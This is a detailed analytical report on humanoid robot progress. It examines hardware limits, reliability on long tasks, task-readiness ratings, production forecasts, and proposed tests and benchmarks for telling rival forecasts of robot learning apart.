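The lack of useful work is a clearer case of the physical reasoning gap. Tangermann reports that Tesla has hundreds of thousands of hours of training data, but its robots can still take days to learn a basic task. Generalist used a similar amount of data for GEN-1, which needed only about an hour of robot data per task. The comparison is loose because Generalist chose its own tasks and used simple grippers instead of a humanoid's hands. But it suggests that many hours of data aren't enough unless the recordings, the training method and the hands are also good.

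NEO provides the clearest evidence about reasoning. It failed to load a dishwasher on its own, but a remote operator can do the job with the same arms and fingers, so the missing part must be control. The operator is slow, though. It is unclear how much of that slowness is due to the robot's body, the connection or the lack of touch, and a perfect model might also be slow.

Hands and durability are recurring problems for humanoid robot companies. XPeng's robot hand lasted a month in a factory. Figure reported that the forearm failed more often than any other part of its robot at BMW, because so many motors and cables have to fit into a small space. According to Tangermann, Tesla is developing a replaceable glove with touch sensors so that it doesn't have to build them into the hand. This would make worn sensors cheaper to replace and address part of Brooks's objection about touch.

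Demand is harder to judge, because companies publish orders more readily than cancellations and rarely say what customers paid or whether they bought more robots after a trial. 芯智讯's *中国厂商拿下全球97%人形机器人市场，智元超宇树居第一* (2026) reports that the United States banned imports of new Chinese-made humanoid models in July 2026. The ban can't explain much of UBTech's slow first half, because it came after the half had ended and Chinese customers make up over 85% of world demand.

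The market analyst Marco Wang blames similar causes: immature AI, too little physical data, hardware that doesn't last and a lack of safety standards. These problems also make each other worse. A fragile hand limits how long a robot can practise and therefore how much data it can collect, and a robot that often makes mistakes strains its hands more.

This record supports the slower forecast, but the delays were only partly due to limits in the robots' reasoning. More video, better simulators or a JEPA might have helped Optimus choose its movements, but they wouldn't have kept its fingers from wearing out. Tesla's missed production targets aren't evidence against any forecast about how robots will learn.

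### The incentive to promise early

Optimistic forecasts can attract investors, engineers and customers years before a robot works, and companies usually lose little when they miss them. At the June 2024 meeting where Musk promised a thousand or more working robots, he also said Optimus could help make Tesla worth $25 trillion. In September 2025, investors valued Figure at $39 billion, although it had shipped at most a few hundred robots.

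Tesla has particular reason to draw attention to Optimus. Its revenue was flat in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income fell by 56% (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*). Shareholders may accept lower profits more readily if they expect Optimus to become an enormous business.

Musk may have believed his forecasts even though he had an incentive to exaggerate. Tesla gave up the factory space of two car models for Optimus and raised its research spending by 69% in a year, though some of that went to other AI projects. This would be an expensive way to get publicity. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to start robot companies, so the industry's forecasts would lean towards optimism even if everyone in it were honest.

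Every forecast in the table that clearly missed was too early, and the companies that met or beat a target had mostly promised a modest number of robots or a simple job. Listed companies such as UBTech and Unitree are easier to hold to account because they publish sales figures. Even so, UBTech raised its target to a level it now looks unlikely to reach.

Musk's longer-range forecasts deserve even less weight than his annual ones. In May 2026 he suggested there could be as many as a billion humanoids within five years, and in September he gave ten years for the same number, as EconoTimes points out.

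Statements that go against a company's interest are more informative. Musk had nothing to gain in October by telling investors that the hands, the durability and the AI all needed more work. He Xiaopeng's remark about hands that last a month made his own product look less useful. Both men's statements agree with what Huang and Hassabis have said about robot hands, and with the views of Brooks, who doesn't sell humanoids.

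## What the gaps imply for forecasts of physical automation

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, rated 14 tasks by how well the best available robot, humanoid or not, could do them without human control. The ratings indicate which jobs robots can already do, which shipment figures and missed deadlines don't show.

Their scale has five steps:

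1. Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in the lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
3. Validated in the lab: robots have most of the required skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled conditions.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the job in the real world, but only in a few places or a limited role.
5. Production deployment: robots do the job commercially, to the required standard, and are worth the money.

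Warehouse picking ranks highest. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, takes items from storage at close to human speed, handles books and bags of sweets, and calls a person when it gets stuck. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots like this succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%.

Parcel sorting was in the middle. A Figure humanoid had moved parcels between conveyor belts for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but at about a quarter of a person's speed. Furniture assembly was at the bottom. In the best demonstration, a robot held one type of plank in place while a person drove all the screws.

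The ratings mostly follow how much control people have over the surroundings. Amazon can design a warehouse around its robots, but people don't redesign their homes for robots. Moving around is also easier than handling things, because a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass. This is why underwater inspection was already in production while watering house plants was still at the second step.

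Other evidence suggests changing several of the ratings:

| Task | Epoch AI's rating, February 2026 | Other evidence | Fair rating now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | None needed | Production |
| Sorting parcels | Validated in the lab | Ambi's machines had sorted over 100 million parcels | Production, at least for simple sorting |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | Weave's robot folds laundry for a business, with some remote help | Pilot |
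| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | In unfamiliar homes, Helix 2.5 made 67% of beds and tidied the toys in 40% of attempts | Validated in the lab |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Skild's S1 made pancakes after one video demonstration | Significant limits in the lab |
| Assembling furniture | Early research | Robots trained in simulation have fastened screws | Early research |

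The parcel rating was arguably too low from the start, though Ambi's machines may not do all the turning and flattening that Epoch AI's version of the task requires. The cooking rating moves up because Rivière and Denain had stressed that no robot had tried to learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations. Helix 2.5 greatly strengthens the evidence that robots can tidy unfamiliar homes, but it fails too often for a pilot. Rivière and Denain think a $20,000 robot would need to fold laundry and clean with over 90% reliability to open up a large consumer market.

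### Reliability on long jobs

Small error rates add up on long jobs. If failures are independent, a job with n steps that each succeed with probability p has a p^n chance of success.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail at nearly two thirds of 100-step jobs. To finish 90% of them, it would need to cut its error rate tenfold, to one in a thousand steps. If error falls with data at a scaling exponent of about 0.3, as several robot datasets suggest, that cut would take roughly 2,000 times as much data.

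Robots can avoid much of this cost by correcting their mistakes. If e is the error rate per step and r is the share of errors that the robot notices and fixes, the chance of finishing becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

With a 1% error rate per step, a 100-step job succeeds 37% of the time. Fixing half the errors after they occur raises that to 61%, and fixing nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same as reducing the error rate to 0.1%.

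Some mistakes can't be fixed, however. A robot can pick up a towel it has dropped, but it can't save an omelette it has burned. This is one reason Rivière and Denain consider cooking so difficult.

The robot also has to notice when something goes wrong, and general multimodal models may help with this. In tests by Anthropic, newer models were better at recognising when a movement proposed by a VLA would fail. Adding a supervising model still made results somewhat worse on tasks the VLA could already do, but the strongest models helped with tasks it couldn't do alone.

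Memory is another limit. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember up to 15 minutes of what it has done, by compressing its observations into text. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, isn't worried. He thinks robotics companies should build models for tasks of five to ten minutes and leave longer planning to general AI companies. That division may not work well if a robot learns something halfway through a job that should change the plan, such as finding a warped panel while assembling a cabinet.

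Reliability matters less when one failure doesn't spoil the rest of the job. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. If a single bad fold had ended the run, a robot with that success rate would have had less than a 1% chance of finishing. But a badly folded napkin doesn't affect the next one, so a laundry can use such a robot long before anyone would trust it to rebuild an engine.

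### What better reasoning would not fix

Even a robot with perfect judgement needs a body that can work all day. Unitree's G1 used to manage about five minutes of carrying a light box before it had to cool down for 30 minutes or more, according to Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Newer versions work for five to 15 minutes and then cool down for ten, so they are still idle 40% to 67% of the time. Unitree builds its robots cheaply, and more expensive humanoids may overheat less.

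A robot that balances on two legs will fall if its motors lose power, and it may land on someone. 1X makes its NEO robot light and flexible to reduce the harm, but still excludes families with young children from its home testing programme. A wheeled base stays upright without power and costs less, though it can't climb stairs.

Some faults appear only with use. Several of Agility's working robots began to fall over when they crouched, but worked normally if they stood up again. The company eventually found that a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable.

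Robots that work near people also need safety systems. Agility plans to run its robots outside enclosures by making them slow down or stop when someone comes close. This should prevent injuries, but a robot in a busy aisle could spend much of its time standing still.

Each new site also takes work to set up. Historically, a robot's purchase price has been well under half the total cost of deploying it. Better AI should reduce the cost of training, but someone still has to fit the robot into the site, connect it to other equipment and check that it is safe. Physical Intelligence says that construction, surgery and warehouse automation would each need "an entire company", though it hopes they will all use its models. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that in October the company was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion. Investors evidently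 expect robots to be used much more widely than they have been so far.

These limits can greatly lengthen the time a robot takes to pay for itself. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If setup doubled the cost to $60,000, and the robot worked 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, it would do five hours of human work a day, worth $150. It would then take 400 days to pay for itself, not counting repairs or supervision. If its hands lasted only a month, as one did when XPeng tried it in a factory, the robot would wear out about 13 sets in those 400 days.

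A robot that pays for itself in 400 days could still be a good investment for a factory. The calculation suggests that robots can spread without working as fast as people, but that durability and setup costs may determine where they spread first.

### Forecasts of how many humanoids there will be

Long-range forecasts of humanoid numbers differ widely, partly because they count different things. In May 2026 Musk predicted at least 100 million humanoids worldwide by 2031, according to EconoTimes. JPMorgan forecasts only American production, at 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids in 2030 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* forecasts more than a billion in use by 2050. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates what factories could make if robots suddenly became good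 enough to do most manual work.

| Forecast | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Humanoids worldwide | At least 100 million by 2031, perhaps a billion |
| JPMorgan | American production per year | 300,000–400,000 in 2030, 1.5 million in 2035 |
| Morgan Stanley | Humanoids in use worldwide | 13 million by 2035, over a billion by 2050 |
| Denain and Rivière | Possible world production per year, if demand surges at the end of 2027 | 1.5–3 million by the end of 2030, plausibly 5–10 million |

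Musk's forecast is almost certainly too high. Denain and Rivière think that humanoid production above 15 million a year by the end of 2030 would require things to go unusually well. Suppose production grew steadily from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 15 million a year at the end of 2030, and kept growing at the same pace. The world would have about 20 million humanoids by May 2031 and fewer than 50 million by the end of that year, even if none wore out.

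JPMorgan's forecast is much more cautious. TMTPost's *摩根大通：到2030年美国人形机器人产量将达30万至40万台* reports that the bank expects US production of humanoid robots to reach 300,000 to 400,000 by 2030. The bank expects labour shortages, falling costs and new factories to increase production, and hardware, training data and computing power to limit it. Most American makers other than Tesla are aiming for 10,000 to 30,000 robots a year. Tesla wants to make about a million a year, so JPMorgan evidently doesn't expect it to reach that target by 2030.

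Morgan Stanley expects slow adoption of humanoids until the mid-2030s. Its figures for 2035 and 2050 imply that the world's stock would double about every two and a half years between those dates. About 930 million of the humanoids would do simple, repetitive work, mostly in industry and commerce, so the forecast doesn't depend on robots that can run a household.

The assumption that humanoids will do this work is weaker. Rivière and Denain found that a human shape is rarely best for industrial jobs, and Vulcan is an arm on a fixed base. Simple work could become largely automated with far fewer than a billion humanoids.

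Morgan Stanley's price forecast may be too cautious. The bank expects prices in rich countries to fall from $200,000 to $50,000 by mid-century, according to humanoid.guide's *Morgan Stanley Sees 5 trillion USD Humanoid Market by 2050*. UBTech's full-size robots already sell for about $109,000 on average, and 1X charges $20,000 for NEO. But cheap robots that can't do much won't replace many workers, so low prices today don't show that adoption will come early.

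The banks, like Musk, stand to gain from interest in robots, because they earn money when clients trade shares or companies raise capital. Morgan Stanley has also named 25 companies that could profit from humanoids, according to humanoid.guide's *Morgan Stanley identifies humanoid robot supply chain leaders*. A huge figure for 2050 attracts attention, and nobody can check it for decades. Morgan Stanley's forecast of slow adoption until 2035 is more credible because it gives clients less reason to buy now.

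### If AI automates AI research

Most of these forecasts could be too low if AI starts doing the research itself. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

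The AI Futures Project shortened its forecast mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, with wide uncertainty. A short timeline helps the AI Futures Project argue that companies should pause or slow down, but the estimate came from outside the group.

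The forecast covers research and office work, so it doesn't directly predict when robots will improve. Progress in that work would most likely help robots through better training methods. If AI researchers found a method that doubled Xiaomi's scaling exponent from 0.30 to 0.60, starting from the same results at 20,000 hours, a 99% success rate would take about 4 million hours of recordings instead of 800 million. Figure receives that much raw video in under three months. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, but if it does, a discovery made on computers could replace decades of recording.

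Binder expects any AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate robots, because remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. People have also done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, which he takes as evidence that robots are limited by control rather than hardware.

NEO's performance partly supports Binder's view, because the robot can do more with a remote operator than on its own, but it is slow even then. There is also evidence that answering spatial questions and controlling a robot require partly different abilities. This weakens the argument that an AI able to do office work will also be able to do physical work, since an AI that can design a bottle cap may still need practice to unscrew one.

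### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder expects robots to build more robots and factories if AI can control machines well enough. To estimate how fast this could happen, he uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it uses. From these, he calculates the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could grow by using its output to make more of everything it needs.

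He finds that such an economy could double its physical output in about a year, or well under two years including construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because a new factory is useless without workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce. Even if an automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. The calculation assumes no new technology.

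Those rates apply only once the automated economy exists. In Binder's model of the transition, total output takes several years to double, because the world starts with few capable robots and few of the machines that make them. Electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Even so, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

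That is faster than Denain and Rivière think likely. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, although converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement, are in the tightest supply. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Even if robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Hands with many motors could triple the number of reducers per robot, so making robots more dexterous could mean making fewer of them.

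Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* is more optimistic. He thinks converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years once the robots are capable enough, and guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones. Denain and Rivière's estimates leave out any speedup from superintelligent AI because they assume that ordinary managers and engineers are in charge.

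AI can speed up planning more easily than it can speed up physical tests. If w is the share of development time that goes on work AI can't accelerate, and AI makes everything else s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

If building and testing robots takes half the time and research takes the other half, speeding up research tenfold makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast research would at most double the pace. Companies can reduce the share of time spent building and testing by using simulation or running many robots at once, but some faults, like the one in Agility's legs, take time to appear.

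One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* uses Waymo's robotaxis to point out that approval and distribution take time too. Binder argues that such delays would postpone rapid growth but not prevent it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon become much richer than its rivals. He is probably right over several decades, but a delay of five or ten years would determine whether any of the forecasts for the 2030s came true.

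The two research groups' forecasts are quite compatible. If automated AI researchers arrived in 2027 and solved robot control by the end of that year, about the fastest defensible case, demand for robots would surge just when Denain and Rivière's scenario begins. The world would then be making a few million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, while billions of people do physical work. Other machines could spread sooner, because factories already make about 570,000 robot arms a year and a good enough model could let many of them do new tasks.

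## Observations that would tell the rival forecasts apart

If AI solved robot control in 2027, tests of robots would show it years before factories could build enough robots for anyone to notice them at work. But most news about robots fits all five forecasts about equally well, so it matters which tests people watch.

An observation helps someone choose between two forecasts only if the forecasts give it different probabilities. Bayes' rule shows how far it should change their mind:

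odds after = odds before × (probability of the result under A / probability of the result under B)

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio.

For example, someone thinks forecasts A and B are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A test then gives a result that had a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B. The result was three times as likely under A, so the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of A. If both forecasts had given the result a probability of 0.6, the odds would have stayed at 1 to 1, however impressive the result looked.

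Even careful research may do little to distinguish the forecasts. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute study that compared a pretrained robot model with specialists trained on single tasks. Across 1,800 physical trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task. The result is useful, but it is compatible with all five forecasts.

The rule also depends on only one forecast being right, but companies mix methods. Figure used simulation to teach Helix 02 to walk and human video to teach its successor chores. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) expects roboticists to use a general model, GPT-6 Astra, to generate simulated environments and training data. Several forecasts could therefore come true together, and most tests measure how much one method adds.

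### Six tests

The table shows how likely each of six results would be under each forecast. The forecasts' backers haven't published these probabilities, so the entries are inferences from their arguments. "Open" means the forecast has no clear implication for that result.

| Result | Multimodal-scaling | Interaction-data | Simulation | Predictive-architecture | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
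| A general multimodal model does contact-heavy jobs on an unfamiliar robot, without robot training | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| On equal budgets, a robot model that starts from a vision-language model clearly beats one that starts from random weights | Likely | Open | Open | Unlikely | Open |
| JEPA clearly beats video prediction on the same data | Unlikely | Open | Open | Likely | Open |
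| A contact-heavy skill learned only in simulation works on physical robots | Open | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Success rates follow the same curve over the next tenfold increase in data | Open | Likely | Open | Unlikely | Likely for Goldberg, unlikely for Brooks |
| Robots work unattended in homes for months by the end of 2030 | Likely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely with today's designs | Very unlikely |

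The last test separates the slower forecast from the others, but it can't show which kind of training is responsible for any improvement. The first five tests are better for showing that.

### A general model on an unfamiliar robot

Researchers are already running versions of the first test. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark in September 2026, ahead of models built for robots. Astra sets the gripper's positions itself, whereas Google's 2022 SayCan system used a language model only to list the steps of a job.

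*Embo-Harness* (2026) reports an 83.3% success rate for a general model on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks. A system built around a language model now leads NVIDIA's leaderboard for the same benchmark with 86.0%, compared with 49.2% for the best VLA and 28.0% for π0.5. Success also rose with model capability in *VIA* (2026), where three OpenAI models using the same interface had success rates of 38%, 73% and 100%.

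These results favour the multimodal-scaling forecast, because people who think robots need recordings of physical work would hardly have expected a general model to outperform π0.5. But the three results shouldn't count as separate confirmations, since they rely on closely related models and mostly on simulation.

General models' lead over specialised ones shrinks or disappears when the hard part is handling the object. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. In Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a specialised model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until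 the researchers told it to hold the handles.

In the largest physical comparison, *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), nine general models controlled a two-armed robot on six tasks. Each model had 20 trials per task and at most 40 actions per trial. The best models scored 45% to 48%, with credit for partial progress. The five strongest stacked bowls in at least 70% of trials. The nine models stood a bottle upright in only 6 of 180 trials, partly because the bottles were near the limit of the arms' reach.

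The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That pace can't last long on this benchmark, because a score of 48% can double only once. Astra graded every trial, including its own, so human graders should check a sample.

General models can already do some harder jobs if they have more time. Leet and colleagues describe another study in which Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight versions of tasks that included assembly, throwing and towel folding, though it needed tens of minutes. In a third study, researchers stopped physical trials after 33 attempts because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements that damaged the robot.

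A demanding threshold would be 80% success on each of ten contact-heavy physical jobs, such as plugging in a cable or screwing on a lid, at a quarter of human speed or faster. The test needs three controls:

- The developer should disclose whether the model's training included robot data. Otherwise "without robot training" is an assumption.
- The robot should be a design that came out after the model's training ended.
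- The model should get only camera images and basic movement commands, and a good VLA should attempt the same jobs under the same time limit.

The third control matters because human engineers can do much of the work in advance by writing ready-made functions. In *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote programs to control simulated robots. Success fell as the researchers replaced ready-made functions, such as one for a complete grasp, with more basic ones.

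### The other five tests

Figure is well placed to run the second test by training the same design twice on the same human video, starting once from a vision-language model and once from random weights. Training the vision-language model on web data already took a lot of computing power, so a fair equal-budget study would include a third version that starts from random weights and gets extra video training to make up the difference. A lead of ten percentage points over about 400 attempts per version would be convincing. Half the attempts should involve unfamiliar objects and instructions, where web data helped π0.5 most. Figure hasn't published such a comparison.

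Testing JEPA against video prediction would require two models with the same recordings, size, computing power and method of choosing actions. JEPA would win if it succeeded ten points more often on physical tasks, or equally often with a tenth of the computing power. The test should also include a VLA trained on the same recordings, because if it beat both, the comparison between them would matter much less. The navigation test by Mur-Labadia and colleagues is the nearest published attempt. On RoboLab's leaderboard, the video-based Praxis-1 is only three points behind the best VLA, which suggests that predicting video is no great handicap on simple tasks, but the leaderboard has no matching JEPA entry.

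The best test of simulation would be handling cloth and flexible cables. A reasonable threshold is 90% success in 100 physical attempts with items that were absent from the simulator. The robot's model should not have been trained on real recordings at any stage, including pretraining, so results like the one from Yang and colleagues' humanoid would not count. Comparison with a second model trained on real demonstrations would show whether simulation had made the robot less reliable. MicroAGI's work on Ethernet cables comes close to this test but has no published success rate. The eventual commercial standard is higher. Rivière and Denain report that the battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability, at human speed, for humanoids that plug in connectors on flexible cables.

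The data-curve test needs a prediction made in advance. Xiaomi's robot failed 25% of the time after pretraining on 20,000 hours of recordings. With an exponent of 0.30, it should fail about 12.5% of the time after 200,000 hours:

25% × 10^(−0.30) ≈ 12.5%

If the exponent fell to 0.15, the failure rate would be about 18%. Xiaomi would need roughly 700 attempts per version to reliably tell 18% from 12.5%, but only about 150 to tell 12.5% from no improvement. The model's size, the second round of training and the test rooms would have to stay the same. Generalist and Figure probably have enough data for a test on this scale, but Figure's published curve for Index measures prediction error, not completed chores.

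Robots would meet a useful threshold for unattended home work if they did five chores in 50 homes for three months, completing at least 90% of jobs to the household's satisfaction with less than a minute of human help per robot per day. Someone other than the robot company should choose the homes, and the results should include robot breakdowns and every remote-control session. Understanding AI reports that a couple of companies plan to put robots into homes by the end of 2026, but expects these deployments to be limited and some to rely heavily on remote control.

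The longest comparable runs have been outside homes. According to Rivière and Denain, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, though people often had to take over in unusual situations.

### Independent tests of robot models

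Companies run most robot tests themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. The best-known attempt to change this is RoboArena, which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, set up at seven universities, all using the same kind of robot arm. It works like this:

1. An evaluator asks a central server for two robot models. The server picks them at random and doesn't reveal their names.
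2. The evaluator chooses a task and arranges the objects.
3. Both models attempt the task, one after the other, from nearly the same starting position.
4. The evaluator scores each model's progress from 0 to 100, says which one did better and explains why.
5. The server combines the results into a ranking.

The basic ranking formula is

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where a and b are the two models' estimated abilities. Atreya and colleagues extended it to allow for tasks of different difficulty.

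To check the method, evaluators ran all seven models on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from 612 blind comparisons matched the full results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

By June 2026, Spirit v1.6, from the Chinese company Spirit AI, led with 1,924 points, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy had 1,881 and its DreamZero 1,763. If the points follow the usual Elo scale, Spirit v1.6's 43-point lead means it would win only about 56% of comparisons with Cosmos3-Nano-Policy.

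The same month, one of RoboArena's organisers reported evidence of manipulation and said the project had changed its procedures, according to Pertsch's *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (2026). It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. RoboArena now marks models with few comparisons. Spirit's model had that mark at the time, so its lead was uncertain.

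RoboArena can show which finished model is better but not why. Two entries may differ in data, size and design, so its ranking can't replace the controlled tests above.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had general models control a simulated Unitree G1. Each model got five practice attempts per task, could keep notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and played a toy piano successfully every time. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. This suggests that handling loose objects is now a better test than movement.

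NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard is less independent because NVIDIA's own models compete on it. NVIDIA says the rankings agree closely with RoboArena's, but it has paused new submissions while it revises the process.

### Why popular evidence is weak

In August 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than the human record. A year earlier, the best robot had needed more than 20 seconds. This improvement doesn't help tell the five forecasts apart, because they all allow for rapid progress in running. They also allow for it in dancing, because, as the robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." Handling a shirt is harder because it changes shape as soon as a robot picks it up.

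An edited video may show only that a robot succeeded once, and even a robot with a 5% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. An uncut hour-long video of the robot working, failures included, is far more informative.

Funding mostly shows what investors believe, and they have backed rival forecasts at once.

Robot shipments can mislead in both directions. They rise when laboratories and entertainers buy robots that can't do chores, and they could stay low for a while after a breakthrough because, as Denain and Rivière point out, production takes time to catch up.

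### What to watch in 2027

According to Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), OpenAI plans to demonstrate a humanoid in 2027, and NVIDIA and Agile Robots plan to release a robot in the first quarter as a model for the industry. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) projects that, if the pace since September holds, within a year the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading physical benchmark, with each task taking minutes and costing about $12. Playground offers robot evaluations to companies, so it benefits from interest in such results, but its projection is unusually easy to check.

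| Date | Event | What would make it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | First months of the home deployments promised for 2026 | A full record of remote help |
| January to March | NVIDIA and Agile Robots' robot | Other laboratories' results on the same machine |
| About April | Deadline for Hassabis's 2025 forecast of useful robot demonstrations | Success rates and speeds |
| During 2027 | OpenAI's humanoid demonstration | Tasks chosen by outsiders, shown uncut |
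| About September | End of Figure's year of heavy spending on data | Completed chores at several sizes of Index |
| November | Deadline for Playground's projection | Blind physical trials |
| End of 2027 | Tesla's latest date for outside deliveries | Repeat orders |

Forecasting platforms, where people estimate or bet on future events, have several relevant questions. The estimates below date from 2025, before GPT-6 Astra, so they can serve as a baseline for measuring how opinion has changed since.

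Traders on Manifold put the chance of a reliable and general household robot before 2030 at 49%, down from 67% early in the year (*Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*). Forecasters on Metaculus were less optimistic, with a median date of August 2032. They gave July 2041 for when a robot that can safely change a baby's nappy will be on sale, though only 18 people had answered that question (*When will there be a robot available for sale*, 2024). A better question for 2027 is when machines will match kindergartners at building with Lego. The median answer from 219 forecasters was March 2027.

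The median forecast for Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was 3.47 million household humanoids sold before 2031. The forecast for a related question was a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would cost less than $20,000 before 2030.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the probability. In mid-2025, Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* gave a 10% chance that Tesla would make 1,000 humanoids of one model before 2028. At several hundred robots a week, Tesla should have passed that number already. But the question also requires the robots to perform tasks under AI control, without direct human control, so the answer may depend on what Tesla's robots can do rather than how many it has built.
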